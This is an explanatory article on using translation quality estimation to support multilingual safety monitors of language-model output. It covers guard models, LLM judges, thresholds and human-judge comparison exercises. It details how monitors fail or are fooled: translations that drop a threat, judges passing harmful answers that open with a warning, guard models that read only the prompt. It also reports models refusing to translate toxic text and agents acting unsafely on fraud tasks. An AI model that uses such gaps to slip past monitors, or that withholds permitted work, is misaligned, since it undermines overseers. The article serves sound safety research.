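# Translation quality estimation as a support for safety monitoring of non-English AI output

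## Monitoring AI output in many languages, and where translation comes in

Translation quality estimation (QE) predicts how good a translation is, using only the source text and the translation itself. It does not need a reference translation, the human version that researchers traditionally compared machine translations against. The translation industry ordinarily uses QE to help separate machine translations that can be used as they are from those that need an editor.

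People use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, in many languages, but most tools for checking what those models write work best in English. Translating the output into English lets these tools check it, but neither an English reader nor an English classifier can tell from the translation alone whether it is accurate. A quality estimation (QE) score might give some warning of a bad translation. Few researchers have tested QE inside a working safety monitor, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as detecting toxic comments or building safety tests.

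### What a monitor does

A monitor is a person or an automated system that reads a model's output or reasoning and flags what is unsafe. Some automated monitors are guard models, which developers train to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Others are LLM judges, general language models prompted to grade another model's output. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests such systems by giving them a user's request and the model's solution, sometimes including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer). The monitor then returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model misbehaved.

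The verdict can be wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

- miss rate = harmful items the monitor fails to flag ÷ all harmful items
- false alarm rate = harmless items the monitor flags ÷ all harmless items

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them harmful. A monitor that flags 15 of the 20 has a miss rate of 5/20, or 25%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless answers, its false alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%. Even at that rate, 49 of its 64 flags are false alarms. Making the monitor more sensitive would catch more harmful answers but also raise more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off across most of the 22 language models they tried as monitors.

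A monitor that works poorly in a language may flag almost nothing written in it, which makes its false alarm rate look excellent. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages and showed that the language a system handles worst can appear the most fairly treated if only false alarms are counted. Comparing monitors across languages therefore requires both the false alarm rate and the miss rate for each language.

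### Why most monitors are strongest in English

The main reason is that most safety datasets are in English only. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published up to December 2024, and found that 113 of them (78.5%) were in English only. Ten were in Chinese only. One dataset covered 106 languages, with test cases machine-translated from English, and the other 143 together covered 31. Research has also focused on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even non-English languages with plenty of data received very little study.

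The shortage is worst for low-resource languages, those with little text or labelled data available for training models. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports 280,355 Amharic documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text, against about 428 million in German, roughly 1,500 times as many. With so little text, a model learns the language poorly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, concludes that developers also have too few human preference judgements from native speakers, and that safety behaviour learned in English transfers unreliably.

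In a passage about image support on its page *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta describes its guard model Llama Guard 4 as optimised for English text and leaves developers to make sure that deployments in other languages are safe. Other guard models are reported to cover more languages, 17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard, but Sabadin and colleagues note that their multilingual training data is largely machine-translated English. Guard models often lose accuracy outside English, though targeted training can narrow the loss. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports a gap of only about 0.01 between English and ten Indic languages on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms.

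### Three routes

An organisation that wants to monitor text in, say, Swahili can go about it in three ways.

The first is to use a monitor that reads Swahili directly, whether a multilingual guard model, an LLM judge or a Swahili-speaking reviewer. A good reader will pick up slang and insinuation that a translation would lose. But automated monitors are limited by the data shortage, and qualified people are scarce, especially for specialised dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking threats, recommends reviewers who combine native fluency with expertise in the danger. Few languages have many such people. Translation also affects this route through the training data. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of safety tests for Southeast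 Asian languages, attributes the failure of many multilingual guard models to recognise culturally specific harm to their reliance on machine-translated examples.

The second route is translate-then-classify. A machine translation system turns the Swahili text into English, and an English classifier judges the result. An organisation can therefore use the best-developed classifiers in every language the translation system covers, even if it has no labelled Swahili data. But the classifier has only the translation to work from. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists the consequences: translation errors carry over into the verdict, meaning drifts (particularly with dialect and mixed-language text), and translation can introduce or hide toxic content. Using an LLM as the translator adds another problem. Bell and colleagues noticed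 that models with safety training sometimes decline to translate toxic text, which leaves the classifier with nothing to judge in the cases monitoring is meant to catch.

In the third route, a person reads the translation. This might be an investigator following up a flag or a safety researcher going through a model's reasoning by hand. A person can ask questions that a classifier cannot, and may notice when a passage makes no sense. But modern machine translations usually do make sense, and a reader who knows no Swahili has little reason to suspect that a fluent English sentence has the wrong meaning.

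These routes are easy to combine. For example, a multilingual guard model could screen all output, and a human would receive a translation only when the model flags something.

### What quality estimation can score

QE works on pairs of texts. In the QE tasks set by the annual Conference on Machine Translation, WMT (2026), the input is a source segment and its translation, with a reference translation optional. Participants had to produce one of three outputs: the error spans in the translation (stretches of text containing an error, each marked major or minor), a single quality score, or a yes-or-no decision on whether the segment is free of errors. Models learn to score translations without a reference by training on human ratings.

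QE scores a translation against its source text, so it can be used on a model's Swahili answer only after a person or system translates that answer into English. The user may have asked the question in English, but QE cannot score the question and answer as a pair because the answer is not a translation of the question. QE is also not involved when a guard model that reads Swahili judges the answer directly. When the answer is translated, the score describes the quality of the translation, so a false or rambling answer can still get a high score if the English is just as false and rambling.

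The 21 language pairs in the WMT tasks all have English, Czech or Chinese as the source language, and none has English as the target. A safety monitor built on English tools needs translations into English, and the WMT results may not hold in that direction.

### Translation quality is not harm

A QE score estimates how faithful and fluent a translation is, not how dangerous the text is. For example, a model might write *Akiongea tena, mpige mpaka anyamaze* in Swahili, which a translation system renders as "If he speaks again, hit him until he goes quiet." The English is accurate and natural, so a good QE model should score it near the top of its scale, even though the text is an instruction to beat someone. The high score only gives a monitor grounds to trust the translation, and the English classifier still has to flag the violence.

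Human annotators of translation errors also judge a translation by its faithfulness to the source, even when the source is harmful. Specia, in *Critical error categories and examples*, instructed professional translators to mark toxic language that a translation introduces or removes. If the source contains toxic words and the translation keeps them, "this is NOT considered an error". A translation that repeats bad advice is also correct, such as when the source wrongly calls a dangerous walk safe.

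The errors that do matter fall into three basic types, which Specia's examples illustrate:

- An **omission** leaves out source content. "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" becomes "You will catch the coronavirus".
- An **addition** puts in content without support in the source. "They are the worst band!" becomes "Cold Play are the worst band!"
- A **mistranslation** renders content with the wrong meaning. "Wash your hands" becomes "Shake hands".

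An error of any type counts as critical when it changes the meaning in a way that could cause harm. Specia excludes clumsy grammar and awkward style, since the reader still understands the sentence. This complicates monitoring, because a score that combines fluency and accuracy may drop for a translation that has poor grammar but conveys a threat clearly. A low score therefore does not indicate that the text is harmful or prove that an English classifier will get it wrong.

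### Four jobs for quality estimation

The most direct use of QE would be to check each translation as it arrives. The system translates the Swahili answer, a QE model compares the English with the Swahili, and the monitor relies on the English only if the score clears a threshold or the QE model finds no serious error. Otherwise the text goes to a second translator, a guard model that reads Swahili, or a bilingual reviewer. The closest established task is the WMT decision on error-free segments, introduced in 2026, which is meant to find translations that people can use without further human work. A safety monitor could tolerate many of the errors that this task counts, as long as the translation preserves the harmful part of the text.

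QE can also help an organisation decide whether to use translation for a whole language. Bell and colleagues used it to score translations of a separate, fixed collection of texts, which gave an estimate of how well each system translates from each language. The higher the estimated quality, the more translation helped in detecting toxic comments. Such an average can guide the decision to build a translation pipeline for Hindi, for example, but it can't predict which individual comments the system will translate badly.

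A third job comes before monitoring starts, when researchers translate English safety tests into other languages. If translation makes a harmful request harmless, the test will record a failure when a model answers it, even though the model has done nothing wrong. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated seven English test collections into 11 languages and scored the translations of six with a QE model called CometKiwi, which gave an average of 0.84. They left out the seventh, a set of real chatbot conversations, because CometKiwi was trained on single sentences and those conversations often ran to several paragraphs and included code. That limitation would matter more in live monitoring, where answers and chains of thought are often long.

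They also used a separate language model to label each prompt as harmful or benign, one language version at a time. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign in translation. Bengali had the highest average QE score of all 11 languages but also the second-highest share of these switches, 8.5%. Not all of the switches can be attributed to the translations, since the model disagreed with the original labels on more than a tenth of the English prompts and may be less accurate in Bengali. Whatever the cause, the problem was not visible in the QE averages. Al Sahili and colleagues use the scores only to rank items within a language, because a given score does not mean the same thing in two different languages, and they do not treat automatic screening as a substitute for bilingual review.

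*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of how the downsides of safety training differ between languages, concludes that translation quality is an implausible explanation for the differences it found, because the best and worst of six languages were only about 0.06 apart on CometKiwi. This argument is weaker if scores are not comparable across languages, since a small gap in scores would then be little evidence that the translations were similar in quality. Native speakers' ratings and a repeat of the evaluation on back-translated text (text translated back into its original language) also support the conclusion.

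The last job is to tell a human reader how far to trust a translation. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) gave 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish a series of 20 English sentences about COVID-19, each with a Spanish machine translation, and asked whether the translation was safe to pass on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Participants decided once unaided and once with help. Highlighting suspected errors in the Spanish with a QE model did not significantly improve their decisions, but a back-translation into English or a short written assessment by an LLM did. The best aid was a table of questions with two sets of answers, one drawn from the English original and one from the back-translation.

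The participants in Ki and colleagues' study could read the source but not the Spanish translation. A safety reviewer who checks a Swahili answer through English can read only the translation, so a back-translation into Swahili would not help. Error highlights might be more useful to this reviewer than they were to the participants, because they would mark English words that the reviewer understands. Ki and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

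## How a quality estimation model scores a translation without a reference

Developers train most QE models on many thousands of translations that people have scored, and the models learn to predict the score a person would give a new one. Other systems skip this training and use a general language model prompted with written instructions for finding errors.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano*, which means "We don't speak Italian". The machine translation is "I don't speak Spanish!", which names the wrong language, changes "we" to "I" and adds an exclamation mark. In the illustration, the translation gets a score of 25%.

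### The human ratings behind the scores

In direct assessment, the oldest rating method still in use, a rater scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, note that most of these raters were not experts. WMT's direct assessments run from 2015 to 2023 and cover nearly 50 language pairs, which makes them the main training material for QE models.

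In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error span and give it a category, such as mistranslation or punctuation, and a severity. A formula turns these marks into a score. WMT's MQM ratings start in 2020, and Juraska and colleagues list only seven language pairs that have them. Just two are into English, from Chinese and from Hebrew.

Error span annotation (ESA) combines the two methods. Raters mark the error spans and their severities but not their categories, then set a slider between 0 and 100. According to Lavie and colleagues, 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. The 25% for "I don't speak Spanish!" therefore lies between broken and flawed. WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025 and moved to a contrastive version in 2026, in which raters judge several translations of the same text together.

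### Adding up the errors

An MQM score starts at 0, and each error takes points off. WMT (2025) set these weights:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Minor punctuation error | −0.1 |
| Any other minor error | −1 |
| Major error | −5 |
| Critical error | −5 (counted as major) |
| Whole segment left untranslated | fixed score of −25 |

Suppose an annotator marks "Spanish" as a major error, "I" as a minor one and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error. The score is then −5 − 1 − 0.1 = −6.1. Another annotator might think the change of speaker misleads the reader and mark "I" as a major error too, lowering the score to −10.1. If the system had returned the Italian untranslated, the score would be −25.

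These weights give no extra penalty to an error that could get someone hurt. Suppose a translation system renders the Swahili threat from the previous section, "If he speaks again, hit him until he goes quiet", as "If he speaks again, wait until he goes quiet". The violence is gone, so an English classifier has nothing to flag. An annotator who marks this as one critical error gives the translation −5. A longer translation that conveys every threat correctly but contains six small grammar mistakes gets −6. A monitor that relied on these scores would trust the mistranslated threat more.

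WMT also adds up the points without adjusting for length, so a long passage with six major errors scores −30, which is worse than the −25 for a passage that the system did not translate at all.

ESA has no such formula. After marking the errors, the rater can move the slider anywhere, so a rater could penalize a dangerous error heavily. But the anchors describe translation quality and do not mention danger, so raters may not do this.

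### Models trained to predict the rating

CometKiwi, the QE model that Al Sahili and colleagues used to score translated safety tests, dates from 2022. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, describe how it gets from two texts to one number:

1. The model joins the translation and the source into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). This goes into an encoder, a network already trained on text in many languages.
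2. The encoder represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer. At each layer a token's vector can draw on every other token in both texts, so the vector for "Spanish" can depend on *italiano*.
3. The model combines the layers in a weighted sum, H = λ Σ βₗHₗ. Here Hₗ holds the vectors from layer l, the weights βₗ add up to 1, and λ is an overall scaling factor. Training sets the weights, and a layer that does not help can get a weight of zero.
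4. A special marker at the start of the sequence stands for the whole pair of texts. A small network turns that marker's combined vector into the score, ŷ.

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss ½(y − ŷ)², where y is the human score and ŷ is the model's prediction. On a 0–100 scale, predicting 65 for a translation that people rated 25 gives a loss of 800, while predicting 30 gives 12.5. Rei and colleagues first trained on 657,000 directly assessed translations in 24 language pairs, and included reference translations to give the model more to learn from. They then trained it further on only sources and translations, the inputs it would have in use. For language pairs without official training data, 500 rated examples were enough to improve the results without harming those for other pairs. This is encouraging for an organisation that wants to monitor a language with little data, since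 a few bilingual raters could produce 500 ratings.

None of these steps explicitly requires a translation to keep its source's meaning. The model learns whatever patterns predict the ratings, and fluent English may be one of them. Lavie and colleagues include two control models in their evaluation to check for this, one that sees only the source and one that sees only the translation. If either control predicts the ratings well, the test does not show that other models are comparing the two texts.

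CometKiwi had no special training on dangerous errors. Rei and colleagues entered it in a 2022 task on detecting critical errors, but used a model trained on ordinary direct assessments to see whether its scores would pick these errors out. A critical error could show up only as a low score, as any other error would.

Later models follow the same plan with more data or larger networks. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (2023) describes general models trained on more than 940,000 rated translations in 38 language pairs. Google's MetricX-25, built by Juraska and colleagues, replaces the encoder with Gemma 3, an open-weight LLM with 12 billion parameters. The modified model averages its token vectors and turns the result into a number instead of generating text. Its input includes the names of both languages and the type of score wanted, ESA or MQM, so one model can predict either. The main version can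 also use a reference when there is one, while the variant MetricX-25-QE uses only the source and translation.

MetricX-25 trains first on direct assessments, then on an equal mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores. Juraska and colleagues left out the 2021 direct assessments of translations into English because of their low quality, which reduces the training data in the direction a monitor needs. They also added artificial examples of kinds of bad translation that are rare in the WMT data, including translations that leave out or add content and fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

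Quality estimation (QE) models also differ in language coverage. Gemma 3 supports over 140 languages, compared with 101 for the model underlying earlier versions of MetricX. BLASER 3, a reference-free QE model presented in *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), accepts more than 1,600 source languages. A monitor needs this broad coverage of source languages. But the human ratings that Alastruey and colleagues collected to test such models cover only 161 language directions, so they cannot be used to measure how well BLASER 3 works for most of those languages.

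A model can score a translation without human ratings. UvA-MT, an entry in the 2025 WMT evaluation, scored each translation by the average likelihood that a language model assigned to its tokens. Lavie and colleagues point out that the same model also competed as a translator, so it scored its own output. If a monitor used one model for both tasks, the same misunderstanding could affect both the translation and the check.

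### Models that mark the errors

A reviewer can tell from a single score that something may be wrong with a translation, but not where. xCOMET (2023) gives both a score and a set of error spans. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) describes it as labelling each span minor, major or critical, but not by type of error, so a mistranslation and a grammar mistake can get the same label.

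Marking spans needs only a small addition to the regression design. The encoder produces a vector for every token, so a second output layer can give each word a label. Neighbouring words with the same label form a span. CometKiwi's word-level version used the labels "OK" and "BAD", and the 2023 version split errors into minor and major. In the Italian example, a good tagger would leave "don't speak" unmarked and label "Spanish" a major error. Rei and colleagues trained some models on scores and word labels together, using a weighted sum of the two losses, and found that this often improved both outputs.

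GemSpanEval, which Juraska and colleagues built from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, writes a list of errors instead of labelling every word. Each entry quotes the faulty text and gives its severity and category. A program then has to find the quotation in the translation, which is difficult when the same text occurs more than once, as it did for 21% of error spans in the English–German MQM data from 2024. Juraska and colleagues therefore trained the model to add neighbouring words when a quotation would otherwise be ambiguous.

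Both designs have trouble with omissions, because missing content leaves no words in the translation to mark. GemSpanEval can quote the missing phrase from the source, but the WMT task does not count such entries. A reviewer who reads only English would learn little from a quotation in Swahili except that something was missing. Question-answering checks, which a later section covers, are another way to look for lost content.

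### Prompted language models

Prompting an LLM to judge translations became a serious alternative in 2023. GEMBA-MQM had GPT-4 list the errors in a translation and their severities, much as an MQM annotator would, and converted the list into a score. Because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, the second version, from 2025, runs ten times on each segment and combines the scores. This makes the result more reliable but multiplies the computation required.

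Guttmann and colleagues wanted organisations to be able to run CompactQE on their own hardware. It uses open-weight models with no more than about 30 billion parameters, such as Gemma 3 27B, on a graphics card with up to 32 GB of memory. Like a translation company, a safety team might value this because it would not have to send users' conversations to an outside provider.

CompactQE uses a single prompt with three worked examples. The model first gives a score from 1 to 100, or 0 if the translation is in the wrong language. It then writes a corrected translation and lists the errors, each with a type, a severity, the words affected and a suggested correction. Since the score comes before the list, it is not a sum of the errors, and the two may disagree. Guttmann and colleagues leave the relationship between the score and the listed errors for future work.

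Their severity levels suit monitoring better than the MQM weights do. Errors that change the meaning or give false information are critical. Errors that make the text awkward but still understandable are major, and typos and the like are minor. A monitor could ignore the overall score and recheck only the translations with a critical error. That would avoid sending clumsy but accurate translations for review, but it would work only if the model finds the critical errors.

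The lists also need cleaning because they sometimes include quotations that do not appear in the translation, or the same error at several severities. Guttmann and colleagues delete the invented quotations and keep only the most severe copy of each duplicate. For Czech–German, this removed 50.4% of the errors listed by Qwen3-VL-30B and 17.9% of those listed by Gemma 3 27B, compared with 6.9% for Google's proprietary Gemini 3 Flash. An unfiltered list from one of the smaller models could therefore waste a lot of a reviewer's time.

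*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a system that prompts GPT-4.1 mini three times. The model checks accuracy using the source and translation together, fluency using only the translation, and consistency of names and terms across the whole translated document. It rates the severity of each error from 1 to 4, and the final score is the negative sum of these ratings, so errors rated 2, 1 and 3 give a score of −6.

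For "I don't speak Spanish!", the fluency pass should find nothing wrong, and only the accuracy pass could catch the mistake. FACET combines the two passes into one score, but a monitor could keep the accuracy score separate so that poor grammar would not lower it. Nobody appears to have tried this in a safety monitor.

*Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) prompts GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off, to score each segment without listing errors or justifying the score. It puts up to 20 segments in each batch to save money. This would suit a monitor that has to check many translations, but the scores wouldn't show a reviewer where in a segment the errors are.

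### From a score to a decision

To act on a score, a monitor needs a threshold. If q is the QE score and τ the threshold, the rule is:

- accept the translation if q ≥ τ
- reject it, and send the text for another check, if q < τ

On a scale where lower scores are better, the signs are reversed.

For its task on error-free segments, WMT (2026) counts a segment as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the raters marked no error spans. "I don't speak Spanish!" meets neither condition. WMT warns participants to check that the threshold of 85 works for scores from other sources before applying it to them, since it depends on how the raters use the scale.

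A better way to choose τ is to test it on translations that bilingual people have already checked. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, explain the method with ten invented segments, six with errors and four without. They sort the segments by QE score and count what each possible threshold would catch:

| Reject scores up to | Faulty translations caught (of 6) | Good translations rejected (of 4) |
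|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0 |
| 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 95 | 3 | 3 |
| 99 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 6 | 4 |

Rejecting everything up to 99 is better than stopping at 95, because it catches two more faulty translations and rejects no more good ones. But one faulty translation has a perfect score of 100, so the only way to catch it is to reject everything. An organisation that only has the budget to recheck three translations in ten has to stop at 93, which leaves undetected errors in four of the ten translations in the table.

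The result depends on what the checkers count as an error. For most of their analysis of real WMT data, Garland and Berger counted any error, but they also tried a cutoff of −5 MQM points, which lets a few minor errors pass. The comparison between QE systems came out much the same. A safety team could go further and set its threshold using only errors that might change the monitor's verdict, though it would have to collect its own labels.

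Sometimes there are no suitable labels for tuning a threshold. Garland and Berger had this problem with Pterodactyl because WMT's 2026 ratings used a new method, so a threshold tuned on the 2025 data might not fit them. They therefore looked for a prompt whose accuracy changed little when the threshold moved slightly, even if another prompt did better at its best threshold. The same approach would make sense for a monitor used in a new language, at least until bilingual reviewers have labelled some examples.

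### Why scores need calibration

The most obvious obstacle to comparing scores is that QE models use different scales:

| System | Output | A better translation gets |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | one number | a higher score |
| MetricX-25 | penalty points, with no upper limit | a lower score |
| CompactQE | 0 to 100, plus a list of errors | a higher score |
| FACET | 0 or below, plus a list of errors | a higher score |

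Converting all the scores to a 0–100 scale would not solve the problem, because the models spread their scores differently. Guttmann and colleagues found that scores from prompted LLMs clustered around particular values with gaps in between, while trained regressors produced a smooth spread. If an LLM gives many translations a score of 85, moving the threshold from 85 to 86 could reject all of them. With a regressor, the same change would affect few translations.

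Scores from a single model can also mean different things in different languages, because training data, raters and grammar differ. Kim and colleagues found that in languages with many word endings, FACET's consistency pass mistook ordinary changes of case or gender for inconsistent terms, and they had to discard the mildest errors it flagged. They rank translation systems only within each language pair because the number of errors found differs by language. Alastruey and colleagues likewise say that reference-free metrics need careful calibration and validation across language types.

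Calibration here means finding out what a score implies for a particular model and language. With enough checked translations, an organisation could set a separate threshold for each language so that the QE model misses about the same share of serious errors in all of them. For example, the threshold might be 0.80 for Hindi and 0.86 for Swahili (invented figures).

A cheaper option is to convert each score into a rank within its language, as the RankedCOMET entry did in the 2025 WMT evaluation. This needs no human labels, but it shows only how a translation compares with others from the same language. If most translations from Swahili are poor, one that ranks above 90% of them may still be unreliable.

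### Long answers and long reasoning

Every QE model can take only a limited amount of text at once. MetricX-25 can handle much longer passages than earlier versions of MetricX because its underlying model, Gemma 3, can take up to 128,000 tokens. Juraska and colleagues also removed the old maximum of 25 penalty points, since a long passage can contain more errors than that. However, most of their artificial bad translations are still single sentences, and the model may still score a long text inaccurately even if the text fits.

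The usual workaround is to split the text into sentences. SEGALE-QE, another entry in the 2025 evaluation, does this for both texts, matches the sentences up, gives any sentence without a counterpart the worst score, 25, and averages all the scores. This detects missing sentences, but averaging can hide them. Suppose an answer has 40 sentences, and the translation renders 39 of them well, with a score of 1 each, but leaves out the one that contains a threat. The average is (39 × 1 + 25)/40 = 1.6, barely worse than the 1.0 for a complete translation. A monitor would do better to use the worst sentence score than the average.

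Splitting also removes context. CompactQE scores each paragraph separately to save memory, so it cannot detect when "she" refers to the wrong person from the previous paragraph. That could matter in a chain of thought, where a model may name a target once and then use only pronouns.

Giving the model the whole document also has limits. FACET's consistency pass does this, and it changed the scores of 10.1% of segments but changed whether a segment was labelled error-free in only 0.7%. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, had trouble tracking recurring names and terms over long texts. Stronger models may do better. For the accuracy and fluency passes, Kim and colleagues split each segment into sentences but kept the segment together in the prompt, which makes the model less likely to skip material and still gives it the surrounding text.

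## Safety judges and guard models that read the original language

A monitor needs quality estimation only if it relies on a translation. If LLM judges and guard models could read every language as well as they read English, there would be little reason to translate model output except to let human reviewers read it.

### An LLM judge compared with people

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere compared an LLM judge with human annotators in ten languages. They translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered the prompts. A third model, unnamed and chosen partly for its low cost, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Annotators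 who knew the language then made the same two decisions.

| Language of the prompts | Judge and annotators disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

English is in the best group, but so are Malay and Swahili, which have far less training data. The judge therefore did not simply get worse as data got scarcer. The tests also differed between languages. The Cantonese and Farsi sets had no jailbreak prompts, the type of prompt that caused the most disagreement in every other language except English.

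The table sorts results by the language of the prompt, but the models often answered in a different one. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. For Telugu, one model gave over 75% of its answers in English. The rates therefore don't reliably measure how well the judge reads Cantonese or Telugu. A live monitor would also receive answers in a different language from the prompt, so it would have to identify the language of each answer before deciding whether to translate it.

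The rates also seem to combine disagreements about acceptability with disagreements about refusals, which matter less for safety. The French annotators agreed with the judge on acceptability 97% of the time, so the 8.3% disagreement rate probably includes disagreements about refusals. In the Japanese team's fuller breakdown of 800 answers, the judge and the annotators disagreed on 218, but 159 of those disagreements were only about whether an acceptable answer counted as a refusal.

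The other 59 disagreements were all answers that the judge passed and annotators found unacceptable. Annotators found 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable, so the judge missed 53% of the answers a monitor is supposed to catch. It raised no false alarms on the 689 acceptable answers. The judge disagreed with annotators about acceptability only 7% of the time because most answers were acceptable.

### Why the judge and the annotators disagreed

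The most common reason was that an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful content. For example, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the annotator thought it encouraged the test. In another case, a model responded to a Telugu prompt with step-by-step instructions, in English, for a deepfake advertising campaign. The judge accepted this because it ended with a short discussion of ethics.

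The judge made the same mistake on English answers, particularly about privacy. Translation would not help with these cases, and a QE model would have no translation error to detect.

Other mistakes depended more on language and culture. Farsi refusals often start with an explanation because a blunt "no" can seem impolite, and the judge tended to miss refusals that came later in an answer. It also missed dangerous details in otherwise safe Farsi answers, such as one that declined to reveal defence secrets but recommended messaging apps for sharing such information. The Cantonese annotator found that the judge did not account for regional context, and the Swahili annotators reported missed refusals and safe answers marked unsafe.

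Human judgements are not a perfect standard either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu each had only one annotator. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Most of the results come from a single run per language. The Japanese team says the exercise took place before February 2025, so current judges may do better.

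### Judging what agents do

The same network later tested judges on AI agents, which plan and use tools as well as write answers. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The tests covered English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Two LLM judges read the record of what each agent did, and human annotators checked their verdicts.

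Averaged across languages, one judge disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators because they missed subtle problems and inconsistencies. The two judges also differed noticeably from each other.

These rates are higher than almost all of those in the earlier exercise, but the tasks were harder to judge and the agents behaved unsafely more often. In English, the agents passed only about 40% of the safety tests, so a lenient judge had many more chances to be wrong. UK AISI does not give a disagreement rate for English, so it is unclear whether the judges were better in English or weak in every language. An organisation with a 25% disagreement rate in Swahili would need to check the English rate before attributing the disagreement to the language.

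### Guard models for many languages

The best multilingual guard models do well on standard tests. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 1.91 million conversations in 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Polish. About 1.47 million of these are machine translations from WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and keep the labels of the English originals. The rest are real conversations between people and chatbots. PolyGuard classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal, and lists the types of harm.

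On a translated test set of 29,000 items, PolyGuard's larger version got an F1 of 87.1 out of 100 for prompts and 74.1 for responses. Llama Guard 3, an earlier guard model from Meta, got 68.0 and 65.7. Kumar and colleagues do not break these scores down by language, but *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) allows a comparison with English. It gives results for several guard models on both the English WildGuard test and PolyGuardPrompts, the 17-language version of that test:

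| Guard model | Prompts, English | Prompts, 17 languages | Responses, English | Responses, 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 86.6 | 85.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | 88.5 | 86.6 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 87.6 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.8 | 68.5 | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 71.5 | 62.4 | 60.1 | 54.7 |

The top three models lose less than two points on prompts and nothing on responses. This is probably the best evidence that a monitor can work without translation, at least in widely used languages. But these scores are averages over 17 languages, so a model could still do badly in one of them. The 17 also include no low-resource languages, which Kumar and colleagues left out because they had no translation models good enough to produce the training data.

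Newer guard models score higher still. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 88.7 on multilingual prompts, compared with 86.5 for YuFeng-XGuard and 58.6 for Llama Guard 3 in the same evaluation. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, report that their model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, scores 83.1 on the responses in PolyGuardPrompts, five points above the best earlier model in their comparison. However, they trained this version on PolyGuard's training data, which resembles the test data.

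HaloGuard also scores a response word by word as a model writes it, so an application can stop a harmful answer partway through. A monitor that translates text before classifying it would have to wait for enough text to translate.

### Does the guard model read the answer?

A guard model can score well on responses without assessing their content, because harmful answers usually follow harmful prompts and the model can rely mainly on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested for this in English with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The first version of their model handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Almost 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first word, so training did little to make it use the rest of the answer.

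They then trained the model on another 106,043 answers designed around its mistakes. About half of the unsafe answers became harmful only partway through, and the training labels marked where the harm started. Averaging the weights of the original and retrained models raised the mean F1 on six English tests from 72.8 to 83.6. This kind of training could also help with the warnings that misled the judge in the joint exercise.

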